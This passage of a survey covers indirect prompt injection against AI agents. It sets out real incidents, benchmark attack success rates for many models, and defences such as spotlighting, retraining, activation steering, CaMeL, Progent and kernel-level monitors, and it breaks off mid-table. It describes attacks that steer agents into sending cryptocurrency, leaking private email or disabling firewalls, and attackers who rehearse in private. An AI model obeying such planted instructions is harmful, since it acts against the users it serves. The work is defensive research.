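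The users were language models and the products did not exist, so these numbers cannot be used to predict how often real customers would give in. Wang and colleagues do not report finding a supplier that does this. Their study is a demonstration, whereas in the Alibaba Cloud case a real supplier wrote instructions for its customers' agents. The harm also differs, because the provider in the study receives no data or access, and the user approves the resulting purchase. A service that checks the agent's permissions, or even asks the user to confirm, would find nothing wrong.

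### Criminal interest and use in the wild

Criminals have a more direct reason to plant text, especially where agents can spend money. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments. Whoever controlled the sites could plant the text, but it could cost money only if the agent that read it had access to a wallet or another means of payment. Cryptocurrency suits thieves because victims usually cannot reverse the payments.

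The following month, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. Such tools let less skilled people try an attack and let anyone try it more often. These reports are good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of losses, because malicious instructions found on a website may not have harmed anyone, and a tool in development may never work.

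The Cline case comes closest to a completed attack, and even there the motive is unclear. Whoever published the altered version could have run harmful code on every computer that installed it, but installed free software instead. That could have been a prank, a warning or a test for something worse, but it does not look much like an attempt to make money.

People other than researchers do therefore plant instructions for agents, and at least one such attempt probably led to a compromised product. The cases here do not show how common successful attacks are. The evidence for what attackers could do is much stronger, because it includes working demonstrations against products from GitHub, Microsoft and Anthropic.

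The published cases could understate the problem considerably. A service's logs look the same whether an employee or a planted ticket prompted a call, so a company may lose data this way without finding out. If it notices, it may blame the loss on an ordinary mistake by the agent. A company that identifies an injection may still not have to disclose it. Cline's release became known quickly because npm is public and outside companies monitor it. Nobody outside an organisation monitors its internal ticket system or payroll database in the same way.

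Some of the evidence could also overstate the problem. Researchers and security companies gain attention from finding attacks, and many of them sell protection. Planted text on a public page may be a researcher's experiment, a joke or, as Kettle found, a defence against unwanted automation. An investigator needs to know who wrote the text and what they wanted before counting it as an attack. To count the attack as successful, the investigator also needs to know what an agent did after reading the text.

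## How often do current models obey injected instructions?

Researchers measure how often agents obey injected instructions by giving them prepared tasks, planting instructions and counting how often the attack works. They can't calculate a rate from real incidents because nobody knows how many planted instructions agents have read and ignored. Results published in 2026 range from 0% to 100%, even for a single model. Much of that variation comes from where the tester planted the instructions, how many tries the attacker had and what counted as a success.

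### How a test works

A test starts with a harmless task, such as summarising a day's email, and a set of real or simulated tools. The tester plants malicious instructions in something the agent will read, runs the agent, and checks whether it carried them out. The most reliable way to check is to inspect the systems afterwards, for example to see whether a payment went out. The tester also checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task.

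Dhouib and colleagues report three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent finishes when there is no attack, utility under attack is the share it finishes when there is an attack, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is met. The attack success rate is misleading on its own, because an agent that stops calling tools is very hard to hijack but also useless. Russinovich rejects any defence whose low attack success rate comes from the model refusing to act.

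Some apparent attack successes would have happened without an attacker. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) runs each case twice, once with planted text and once with harmless text in its place, and subtracts the rate of forbidden actions in the harmless runs from the rate in the attacked runs. If an agent takes the forbidden action in 12 of 100 attacked runs and 2 of 100 harmless ones, the attack accounts for only 10 of the 12 percentage points.

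Much of this work builds on AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments, each with its own list of attacker's goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
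| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases contain only 27 different injected goals. An agent that always carries out one particular office goal will therefore fail 40 cases because of one weakness.

AgentDojo is also only one benchmark, and models can change places on another. Dhouib and colleagues ran two undefended models on AgentDojo and on two other sets of tests, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

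| Model | InjecAgent (basic version) | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.0 | 39.5 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 26.7 | 11.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma looks safer on InjecAgent, but Nemotron looks safer on AgentDojo. Part of Nemotron's advantage on AgentDojo may come from its lower capability. Without any attack, it finished only 48.5% of the user tasks, against Gemma's 84.5%, and an agent that often fails at the user's task will probably often fail at the attacker's too.

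### LivePI: a working agent with real accounts

For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed the open-source agent OpenClaw on a virtual machine. They connected it to working email, chat, web and code repository accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance, all of which they controlled. They used working accounts because simulated email can show that an agent tried to send a message, but not whether a real mail account would have allowed it to.

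The researchers planted text in seven places, wrote it in twelve styles and gave the attacker five goals, such as switching off the firewall, forwarding a summary of private email or transferring cryptocurrency. Not every combination made sense, so they tested 169 of the 420 possible combinations. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text had affected the run and the agent had achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged this from the record of the run. Where the goal left a concrete trace, the researchers also checked sent mail, transactions and security settings.

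The results for the five models, in percent, were:

| Where the text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local documents | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
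| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

The group chat row reflects OpenClaw's design more than the models' behaviour. Zhao and colleagues traced how messages reached the context and found that OpenClaw labelled anything posted in a group chat "user", while it gave the results of its tools a tool label. A stranger's message therefore looked like a request from the person the agent worked for. Even an account that had no permission to message the agent privately could send such a message from inside a group. Better training against planted text in tool results would hardly help, because the harness had mislabelled the text before the model saw it.

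This one fault accounts for most of the failures by the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 18 cases, 15 of them group chats. Without the group chats, its failure rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%, while GPT-5.3-Codex's would still be about 20%. The totals also depend on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. If all five rows counted equally, Opus 4.6's failure rate would be about 30% instead of 10.7%.

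The email and document figures are more informative about the models, but each case had only one recorded run. Opus 4.6's 2% on email is one success in 50, and a second run might have produced none or three. The judge also came from the same family as one of the models it judged. Zhao and colleagues describe the repository results, which come from four cases, as a warning and not an estimate of how common such failures are.

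With an added filter on incoming text and a set of rules on tool calls, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the attacker's goals, though some of the rules were written with these attacks in mind.

In LivePI, writing styles also differed between channels, so the table does not isolate the channel's effect. A cleaner design would change one variable at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, presents such a method, with an adaptive attacker, from a study of 14 models.

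### One attempt and a whole campaign

LivePI's attacker had one try at each case. A real attacker can usually try again, so some tests also report the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

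If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, close to the measured figure for ten. A hundred attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, far above the measured figure for a hundred. The gap is probably because some targets are much harder than others. Among the cases where the first ten attempts failed, the chance of success per attempt over the next ninety averaged only about 0.65%.

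So testers cannot calculate the rate for campaigns from the rate for single attempts, and have to measure both. In 37% of the cases, all hundred attempts failed, a larger share than the simple formula would predict. But this offers little reassurance to an operator who doesn't know which kind of case their own deployment resembles.

The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from Claude Opus 4.6's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

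### What developers report for newer models

The rates for later Claude models are much lower. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the pair that followed in November, that each Fable and Mythos pair is one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but was otherwise broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents.

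Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that went through the same system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk depends heavily on what the 0.41% is a share of. If it is a share of attempts, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average. An attacker who made all 200 attempts would then succeed in 82% of scenarios if no scenario fell more than once, but in only 0.41% if the successes all came from scenarios that fell every time.

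The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents using Opus 5, a later model, in 129 test scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, and even if future attacks resemble the tested ones, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who puts the rate at about zero when three protections work together: the model's own training, probes that detect injections, and Auto Mode, a setting in the company's coding agent. An organisation that connects the same model to its ticket system through its own harness, rather than using the whole product, may have only the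 protection from the model's training.

Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 system card that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection. An operator who upgrades for better coding may therefore get an agent that is more vulnerable to injection, and needs to test again.

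According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. It therefore failed about 0.01% and 2.87% of the time, respectively. One would expect this gap if it is easier for models to put the operator's instructions above a user's than to decide which parts of a tool result to act on.

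PromptArmor claims that its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, succeeded in attacking leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It says that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model is unusually resistant to the standard tests but not immune. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that every model is vulnerable.

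GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because the first comes from OpenAI's own evaluation and the second is a rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's cases. The difference between Opus 4.5's 33.6% and Opus 5's 2.0% is not a reliable measure of progress either, because Gray Swan has run more than one benchmark and the two figures may come from different ones. Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on coding.

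Zhao and colleagues describe Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark as a private test built from a public competition that drew 1.8 million attack submissions. Keeping the test private makes it hard for developers to train on the answers and keeps working attacks out of circulation. But outsiders cannot inspect the cases, so they have to take the reported rates largely on trust.

### Marking and filtering the text

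Some defences change what the model reads without changing the model itself. Spotlighting, which Microsoft had built into part of its Azure DevOps server, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A detector such as PromptGuard 2 is a separate classifier that looks for injections in incoming text.

Dhouib and colleagues tested these on Gemma-4-12B with AgentDojo, alongside two defences that retrain the model. The figures are percentages:

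| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 83.5 | 64.4 | 34.1 |
| Spotlighting | 80.4 | 55.8 | 43.9 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| SecAlign++ (retraining) | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| RAISED (retraining) | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |

Spotlighting did not help in this test, and the agent did less useful work with it. On Nemotron it made almost no difference (11.4% against 11.7%). Other models may respond better to the marks, but after this result an operator cannot assume they do.

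Alpay and Alpay explain why marking can never be more than a request. Let $q$ be the chance that a defence leaves the attacker's text where the model can see it, $p_{\text{open}}$ the chance of a violation when it does, and $p_{\text{closed}}$ the chance when it has removed the text. The overall risk is

$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

Marking text doesn't remove it, so $q$ is 1 and the risk is $p_{\text{open}}$ for that model. The risk may be low, but nothing outside the model keeps it low. A filter that deletes the text lowers $q$. Alpay and Alpay ran their experiments on two very small models, so their results are weak evidence about current products, but the argument does not depend on a model's size.

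PromptGuard 2 lowers $q$. It cut the attack success rate by more than half, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. This is probably because a detector that discards a suspicious email also discards the information the user needed from it. In a support queue, a customer could then stop the agent from handling a ticket by including text that sets off the detector. Detectors also miss some attacks, and 16.1% of all attacks still succeeded here.

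### Training the model to resist

Other defences change the model. One, described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (OpenAI, 2024), trains it to rank its sources of instruction, with the operator first, the user next and tool results last. This gives the role labels in the context some of the force they otherwise lack. The model learns a strong tendency to follow the ranking but can still violate it.

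SecAlign++ trains the model to prefer the user's task over the injected one. It reduced the attack success rate on Gemma to 1.1%, but the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell by about seven points on AgentDojo and by sixteen on AgentDyn, from 61.7% to 45.6%. More training would have lowered the attack success rate further but also damaged the model's general abilities.

Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to keep the resistance without that drawback. They first have the original model create small tool-using tasks, solve them, and write injections for the tool results. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on legitimate guidance from a tool, such as a next step named in an error message. They also save the original model's next-token probabilities from when it solved the tasks without the injections.

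A second copy of the model then learns to reproduce those probabilities, whether or not the injection is present. This is called self-distillation, because the model serves as its own teacher. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the original model's probabilities for token $i$ on the clean run, $h'_i$ is the text so far, with or without an injection, and $p_\theta$ is the new model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they match. The injection never changes the target, so the new model learns to carry on as if it were not there. Since the legitimate guidance is in both versions, the model has no reason to learn to ignore it.

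On Gemma, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell by only one point, or about one in 97 AgentDojo tasks. Utility under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, since an agent that ignores the injection can continue with the user's task. RAISED also completed the example tasks that the other trained versions had abandoned, such as the password change. With Qwen3.8-27B, which was already fairly resistant, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 5.8% to 0.9%.

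However, all these attacks were static, meaning they were written in advance without access to the defended model. The 1.0% rate therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt after a failed attempt. Dhouib and colleagues present RAISED as one layer of defence, not a substitute for access control and least privilege.

### Steering the model's activations

Russinovich's CounterSteer leaves the model's parameters alone and edits its activations as it runs. It subtracts the "treat this as an instruction" signal, which had made models more obedient to planted text when he added it. At a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, the software replaces the activations $h$ for each token of a tool result with

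$$h' = \|h\| \cdot \frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}}{\|h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}\|}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the direction of the signal, $\sigma$ is its typical spread, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The fraction keeps the overall size of the activations the same, so the edit changes only their direction. The software applies the edit to every tool result, harmless or not, and never to the user's request. It therefore has no detector for an attacker to fool, and it needs only the positions where each tool result begins and ends.

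With the defence on, the success rate of AgentDojo attacks against five open models fell from 10%–49% to 0.6%–7.9%. Ignoring differences in typography, the models kept 93% to 100% of their success rate on tasks without an attack, although tasks that required reasoning about the content of tool results sometimes suffered more. Russinovich also replayed 2,052 attacks from a public contest to hijack an email assistant, and none succeeded.

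CounterSteer is still weakest against parameter manipulation. It also requires access to the model's activations, so only whoever runs the model can use it. A company that uses Claude or GPT through an API cannot install it, though the provider could.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low figures so far come from fixed sets of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but had tested them with attacks that weren't designed to get around them.

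Since then, more developers have tested their own defences this way, with mixed but better results. Russinovich used an automated attacker that adapts its text across a whole benchmark. His defence reduced the attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Under the same attack, the best filter that had preserved useful work was hardly better than no defence. He also tested an attacker assumed to know the exact edit his defence makes and to be able to compute the best text against it, and at most 2 of 52 runs ended in compromise. A separate trial-and-error search still succeeded in 3 of 18 tool hijack cases.

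An adaptive rate of about 18% is far below 90%. It is more than twice the highest rate on AgentDojo with CounterSteer on (7.9%), but close to the worst result on Russinovich's other fixed attacks (17%). The 18% and 90% rates are not directly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues were trying to break other people's work, whereas Russinovich was testing his own. Their results are a good reason to wait for an independent attempt before relying on the 18% figure.

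Developers also use automated attackers to produce training material. They collect the attacks that work and retrain the agent on them, and it seems obvious that more attacks should make a better defence. A November 2026 experiment, which Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes, found otherwise. Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, retrained a copy of the model on each tool's results, and then attacked both copies with three methods that neither had met:

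| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers think this is at least partly because an attack tool that finds a successful trick keeps using it. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so trivial changes can pass for new attacks. The model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks but remains vulnerable to others.

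A gap of eight tasks in 40 could be partly due to chance, and the researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups, which makes chance less likely. Both models in the comparison were retrained, so it does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training. It does weaken the common sales claim that an agent has been tested against thousands of successful attacks, because those attacks may be of very few kinds.

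The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models tested. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). The training did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on clean tasks. It finished 63 of 97 (64.95%), up from 60 (61.86%).

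### What a low rate is worth

These results may mean that attacks are starting to take more effort. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need between two and three on average to hijack the undefended Gemma, and about a hundred after RAISED. Someone who has to file a hundred strange tickets to get one refund may give up, or staff may notice. Lower success rates also protect against attackers who plant one text in many places and never return to it. Much of the malicious text on public websites is probably planted this way.

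Another reading is that any rate above zero leaves a way in for a persistent attacker. An attempt that succeeds after many failures can do as much damage as one that succeeds immediately. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved. When a developer fixes a flaw in ordinary software, the input that exploited it normally stops working, whereas retraining a model to resist an injection only makes it less likely to obey.

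How far the first reading holds depends mostly on whether failed attempts risk alerting the target. They do if each one goes to the real target, where someone may see it. The risk is much lower if the attacker can buy the same product, or download the same model, and practise in private. Adnan Khan did this for a good purpose when he tested his injection on a copy of Cline's repository before publishing his findings. A criminal who rehearsed the same way could make 250 attempts without the target seeing any of them, then file only the ticket that worked. That ticket's chance of success could be far higher than the 1% measured on a benchmark.

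## What can checks between the model and its tools prevent?

An attacker who has tested a ticket in private may well get the model to obey it. But the model can only write a tool call, and the harness has to run it before anything happens. A policy monitor is ordinary software outside the model that checks each proposed call against fixed rules and allows or refuses it. The monitor does not interpret the ticket, so persuasive text in the ticket has no effect on it.

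A monitor in the harness can also apply rules that an internal service cannot. The harness has the user's request, which the service never receives. It made every earlier tool call, so it can record where each piece of data came from.

### Four checks on one request

Suppose Mehta asks the support agent to summarise the open tickets and email the summary to her manager, Okafor. This takes two calls, one to list the tickets and one to send the email. The table applies four checks to her request, from weakest to strongest, each added to the ones above it:

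| Check | Rule for this request | Stops | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | Only the ticket list and email | A refund | An email to a stranger |
| Check on arguments | Email only company addresses | An email to a stranger | An email to the wrong colleague |
| Permission tied to the task | One email, to Okafor | An email to the wrong colleague | A confidential ticket sent to Okafor |
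| Rule on data flow | Send data only to people who may read it | A confidential ticket sent to Okafor | A false summary sent to Okafor |

A tool list is the easiest check to write, but it can only allow a tool or remove it. Mehta's task needs the email tool, so the list cannot control where the email goes. An argument check can, if it interprets each argument exactly as the tool will. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 variants of harmful calls against monitors of increasing strength. A tool list allowed 27 of them, simple argument checks allowed 18, more careful argument checks allowed 6, and a monitor with task permissions and a flow rule allowed 1.

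An operator can write argument checks once and use them for every task, but task permissions have to come from each request. Mehta may email anyone in the company, but for this task the agent may email only Okafor. A data flow rule needs still more information, because the monitor has to determine who may read a summary that the model has just written.

### Labels that follow the data

Taint tracking means recording which data came from untrusted sources and following it through later steps. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it:

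$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Suppose Mehta, Okafor and Silva may read an ordinary ticket, but only Mehta and the HR department may read a complaint about a colleague. Only Mehta may read a summary of both, so the monitor blocks the model from emailing it to Okafor. It would block the email even if the summary left out the complaint, because it cannot detect which of the tickets the model used.

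Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The first allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and the second allows data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule would not prevent an unwanted refund, but it limits where a compromised agent can send confidential data. Even with both rules, someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn a little about what it read.

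These rules block legitimate actions when an operator applies them to an ordinary agent. Once the tickets are in the context, everything the model writes counts as untrusted, so the monitor blocks even the email that Mehta asked for. With no attack present, an agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's messaging tasks without the rules and 20.0% with them.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

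One solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed giving the tools to one model and having a second model, which has no tools, read the untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL in 2025. Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), having seen little progress towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years.

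For Mehta's request, the model with the tools would write a short program, roughly like this:

```
tickets = list_tickets(status="open")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
send_email(to="okafor@example.com", body=summary)
```

The technology site TechSpot describes the main parts of the process, which here would go as follows:

1. The planning model receives Mehta's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any tickets.
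2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the tickets and stores them under the name `tickets`. The planning model can use that name but cannot see the contents.
3. The reading model receives the tickets and writes the summary. It has no tools or memory.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the tickets. Each value carries its permissions with it, including who may receive it.
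5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these permissions against the policy. If Okafor may not read one of the tickets, it blocks the email or asks Mehta to confirm.

A planted ticket can mislead the model that reads it and corrupt the summary. But it cannot add a refund, because the program has no line that issues one, or change the recipient, because the address did not come from a ticket.

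CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) reports a larger drop for CaMeL on most of the same benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 38.0% of harmless tasks, down from 57.6% without a defence, and the average run took 165 seconds instead of 11. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results, because CaMeL's planning model has to write a complete, correct program without seeing any of the data.

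### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Planning ahead is harder if Mehta asks the agent to read the tickets and deal with whatever they need. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on the data. By their percentages, it does in about 20 of the 97 tasks, including 7 of the 16 banking tasks but only 2 of the 40 office tasks.

The FIDES system lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. It replaces a tool result with a variable name only if showing the result would make the context less trusted. The model can pass the hidden text to another tool, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

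Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model may answer only yes or no. If it answers yes, it extracts the date and guests into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. An attacker could still get a false meeting into the calendar, but a yes or no cannot carry instructions to the planning model. Strictly speaking, using the answer this way breaks the rule that nothing untrusted may influence an action, so the operator has to make an exception for such short answers.

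The tested version of FIDES did not restrict answers in this way. With its rules on, none of the attacks succeeded after Costa and colleagues had checked the benchmark's scoring by hand. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text therefore prevented most attacks, but it took the rules to stop the rest. These are the shares of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed, in percent:

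| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered some of the lost work but still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some failures were by design. In several banking tasks, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file, but FIDES blocks payments based on untrusted files. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the variables, and o1, a stronger model, did better.

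*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the permissions change during the task. In its example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read email and post on Slack. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, it may send Slack messages only to that name.

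A language model writes these rules and proposes each change, so planted text could fool it. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove whether a set of logical conditions can hold at once, to compare the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any change that adds a permission needs approval. If an email the agent reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox, and the rule-writing model proposes adding permission to send email, the proposal goes to the approver. The solver can prove that a change adds permissions, but it can't determine whether the user would want the change.

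On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing how much useful work the agent completed. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. But the approver in this test accepted every request, so the solver's check could not block anything, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well the rule-writing model resisted the attacks. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each added permission, no attack succeeded.

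### Running the model twice

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues designed, tests whether a proposed call depends on instructions in the tool results, without needing a policy for each task. The model runs a second time on the same request and action history, but another model first rewrites the tool results to sound less like instructions. If the call appears again, AttriGuard attributes it to the user's request and allows it. If the call disappears, AttriGuard blocks it. When both runs call the same tool with different arguments, a third model judges whether the call still fits the request.

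The rewritten results are a rough substitute for the clean context in Dhouib and colleagues' definition of robustness.

AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks in its main tests. An adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 tries at each of 61 cases succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.6%) and 6 with Llama 3.3 70B (9.8%). MELON, another defence, had stopped every fixed attack on those 61 cases with Gemini, but failed in 82% of them under the same adaptive attack. AttriGuard took 32 seconds per run with Gemini, much less than CaMeL. However, it depends on language models at every stage, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no proof of security.

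They also left out tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file". If a stranger can edit the file, comparing two runs cannot separate the stranger's instructions from the user's.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Rules on tool calls are less useful when one of the tools is a command line. Cline's agent could run shell commands, and a rule that allows them allows almost anything the machine can do. But any program a command starts must still go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a defence built for Linux that applies its checks in the kernel.

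Argus captures what the user typed and derives permissions from it. A request to summarise a report gives the agent permission to read that file but not to delete it. Ordinary work inside the project folder goes ahead without delay, but Argus holds riskier operations, such as sending data over the network or changing files elsewhere, until it has checked them. It also tracks taint between programs. If one program reads a stored password and passes it to another, the second may send data only to destinations that the user's request supports, unless a further check approves.

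If fixed rules do not determine whether to allow the operation, another language model checks whether it fits the request. If Argus blocks the operation, it stops the program that attempted it but leaves the agent running, so the agent can try to finish the user's task another way.

The tests used 126 attack scenarios, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs:

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms on harmless runs |
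|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Kashyap and colleagues report an average defence success rate of 74.1% with Argus, compared with about 45% without it. Both rates include attacks that the model itself refused to carry out.

With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped every attack that tried to run the attacker's commands, but only 20% of those that used planted search results to send data out. At the kernel level, such an attack looks much like an ordinary search or web request. A refund sent to an approved payment service would probably look ordinary too, because Argus classifies a connection mainly by its destination.

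In the same scenarios, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks with GPT-5.1. The agent completed 77.0% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 98.2% with Argus. CaMeL's poor result is surprising after its perfect scores on AgentDojo. Part of the reason may be that the agent in this test worked through shell commands, which are harder to cover with precise rules than separate email and payment tools. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the malicious instruction was also in the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted.

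### The four checks compared

Aljumaily and colleagues tested the four kinds of check under the same conditions, but combined task permissions and a flow rule in one monitor. Their study used both real models and a simulation.

In the real runs, two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, worked as agents on 13 tasks with simulated tools. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defence. The table gives the share in which the attacker's goal was met:

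| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
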